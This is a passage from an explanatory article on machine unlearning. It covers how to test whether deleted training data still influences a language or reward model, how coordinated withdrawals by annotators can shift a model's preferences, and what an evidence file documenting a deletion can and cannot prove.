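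The last row looks most like a real deletion, but the brief training in that test used unrelated data. In the main experiments, training on a tenth of the removed texts was enough to restore performance. The method also lowered the model's accuracy by 14 points on the texts it was meant to keep.

To show that a trace of deleted data remains, a tester should also train a model that never saw the data and check whether the edited model learns it faster. *Lost but not erased* (2026) used this design on speech models that had first learned German and then switched to another language. These models relearned German faster than models that had first learned English, but lost the advantage when the researchers replaced their earliest layers. Ordinary further training had hidden the German but left some trace of it.

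Asking a question in another language can expose a superficial deletion. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model learned the same material in English, Chinese and Russian. Unlearning in English lowered its score by 93 points on English questions, but by only 9 on Chinese and 4 on Russian ones. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a model, also unlearned in English, that passed a forgetting test in romanised Hindi but failed it in Hindi's own script. If the company checks whether run 41 still repeats the question about the father, it should ask in several languages and scripts.

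These experiments concern texts, facts and languages, and there seems to be no equivalent for preferences. The company could run such an experiment by fine-tuning an edited reward model and a retrained one on a few of the deleted comparisons. If the edited model returned to the annotator's preferences much sooner than the retrained one, the deleted comparisons probably still had some influence on it. The test would reveal little about a common preference, because both models would already have it before fine-tuning.

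### When many annotators withdraw

A company can carry out every deletion perfectly and still end up with a very different model. Cianfarani and Cohen study how this depends on who makes the requests. Adaptive requesters watch how the model changes before deciding what to delete next, and collective requesters know everything in the dataset.

The simplest example has two groups of records, and the model forgets a group only when every record in it is deleted. The groups have the same expected size, and the requesters can delete only that many records. A requester who cannot see the actual group sizes picks a group and erases it half the time. Requesters who know the sizes pick the smaller group and succeed three-quarters of the time, so coordination makes them 1.5 times as effective. In another example, adaptive requesters who could not see the dataset did 1.064 times as well as non-adaptive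 ones. Rare preferences are similar to these groups, because a preference may survive until the last few people who share it withdraw their data.

The effect was much larger in an experiment with an image classifier. Cianfarani and Cohen deleted 9,000 of 25,000 training images and retrained after every 1,000 deletions. They chose images at random or by Shapley value, an estimate of how much each image contributes to accuracy.

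| How they chose the deletions | Accuracy after 9,000 |
|---|---|
| At random | 83.2% |
| Most valuable first, in an order fixed at the start | 81.6% |
| Most valuable first, recalculated after each round | 62.7% |

The researchers designed these requests to do as much damage as possible, which real annotators probably would not do. Still, most studies of unlearning delete records at random, so a method's good results may not hold when requests follow a pattern. With SCRUB, an approximate method, the fixed-order deletions did not appear to reduce accuracy at all. A company might welcome that, but it also means the edited model did not match a retrained one.

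Annotators who share a view may well withdraw together, for instance in protest at how a company uses its models. Suppose annotators make 100,000 comparisons between gentle and direct advice, each annotator always prefers one kind, and those who made 12,000 of the comparisons withdraw.

| Who withdraws | Gentle to direct | Ideal policy gives gentle advice, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 55,000 to 45,000 | 88% |
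| A random selection | 48,400 to 39,600 | 88% |
| People who prefer gentle advice | 43,000 to 45,000 | 39% |
| People who prefer direct advice | 55,000 to 33,000 | 99% |

Real training would probably change the model less, but the direction would be the same. Each request is legitimate, and an audit of each deletion would find nothing wrong, yet in the third row the model has switched to the other side's preference. If more people who like gentle advice then leave because the model has become blunt, it will become even blunter.

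The company therefore also needs to check whose preferences remain. It can compare the remaining annotators with the original group by country, vendor or survey answers if it recorded totals before erasing individual profiles. It could then collect new comparisons from people similar to those who withdrew, a remedy that Cianfarani and Cohen suggest in general terms but did not test. Giving more weight to a group's remaining members would also help, if there are any. Either remedy partly restores the influence that people withdrew, so the company should tell them if it uses one.

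### The evidence file

For the annotator's 200 choices, which the company stored as 600 comparisons, it could put together a file like this:

| Item | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| List of the 600 comparison IDs matched to the request | Which rows the company looked for | That the annotator has no others under a second ID |
| Hashes of prefs-7 before and after, lodged with an outsider | The new file lacks the 558 rows that had been in it | That no backup or other file holds them |
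| Storage search, backup expiry dates and the university's reply | What each party says it did | That any of them found every copy |
| Lineage record for run 41, RM-6, and runs 44 and 45 | Which recorded models the comparisons reached | That nobody trained an unrecorded model |
| Retraining logs, seeds and checkpoint hashes | If an outsider repeats the steps, that they produce these weights | That no copied comparison entered under another ID |
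| Signed hash of the model in the product | Which weights the company says it serves | That it serves them, unless an outsider checks |
| Prompts used to look for the annotator's text, with the outputs | The model did not repeat it in those tests | That no other prompt would bring it out |
| Margins and behaviour compared with several retrained models | How close the models are on the tested prompts | That they match on everything else |
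| Totals by annotator group, before and after | Whether the mix of people changed | How far the model's preferences changed |

If the company retrained from scratch, the logs matter most, and the behavioural tests mainly guard against mistakes such as loading the wrong checkpoint. If it edited the existing weights, the logs show only that it ran the edit, so it has to rely more on the comparison with retrained models. If it erased the rows and left the models alone, it should end the file with the lineage record and note that the models were not changed.

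The file should not become another copy of the data. The company can give the annotator the list of IDs and a summary, which should state that the old checkpoint from run 45 is still on other people's computers. The search prompts may contain the annotator's own words, so the company can restrict access to them and keep them only as long as it needs them.
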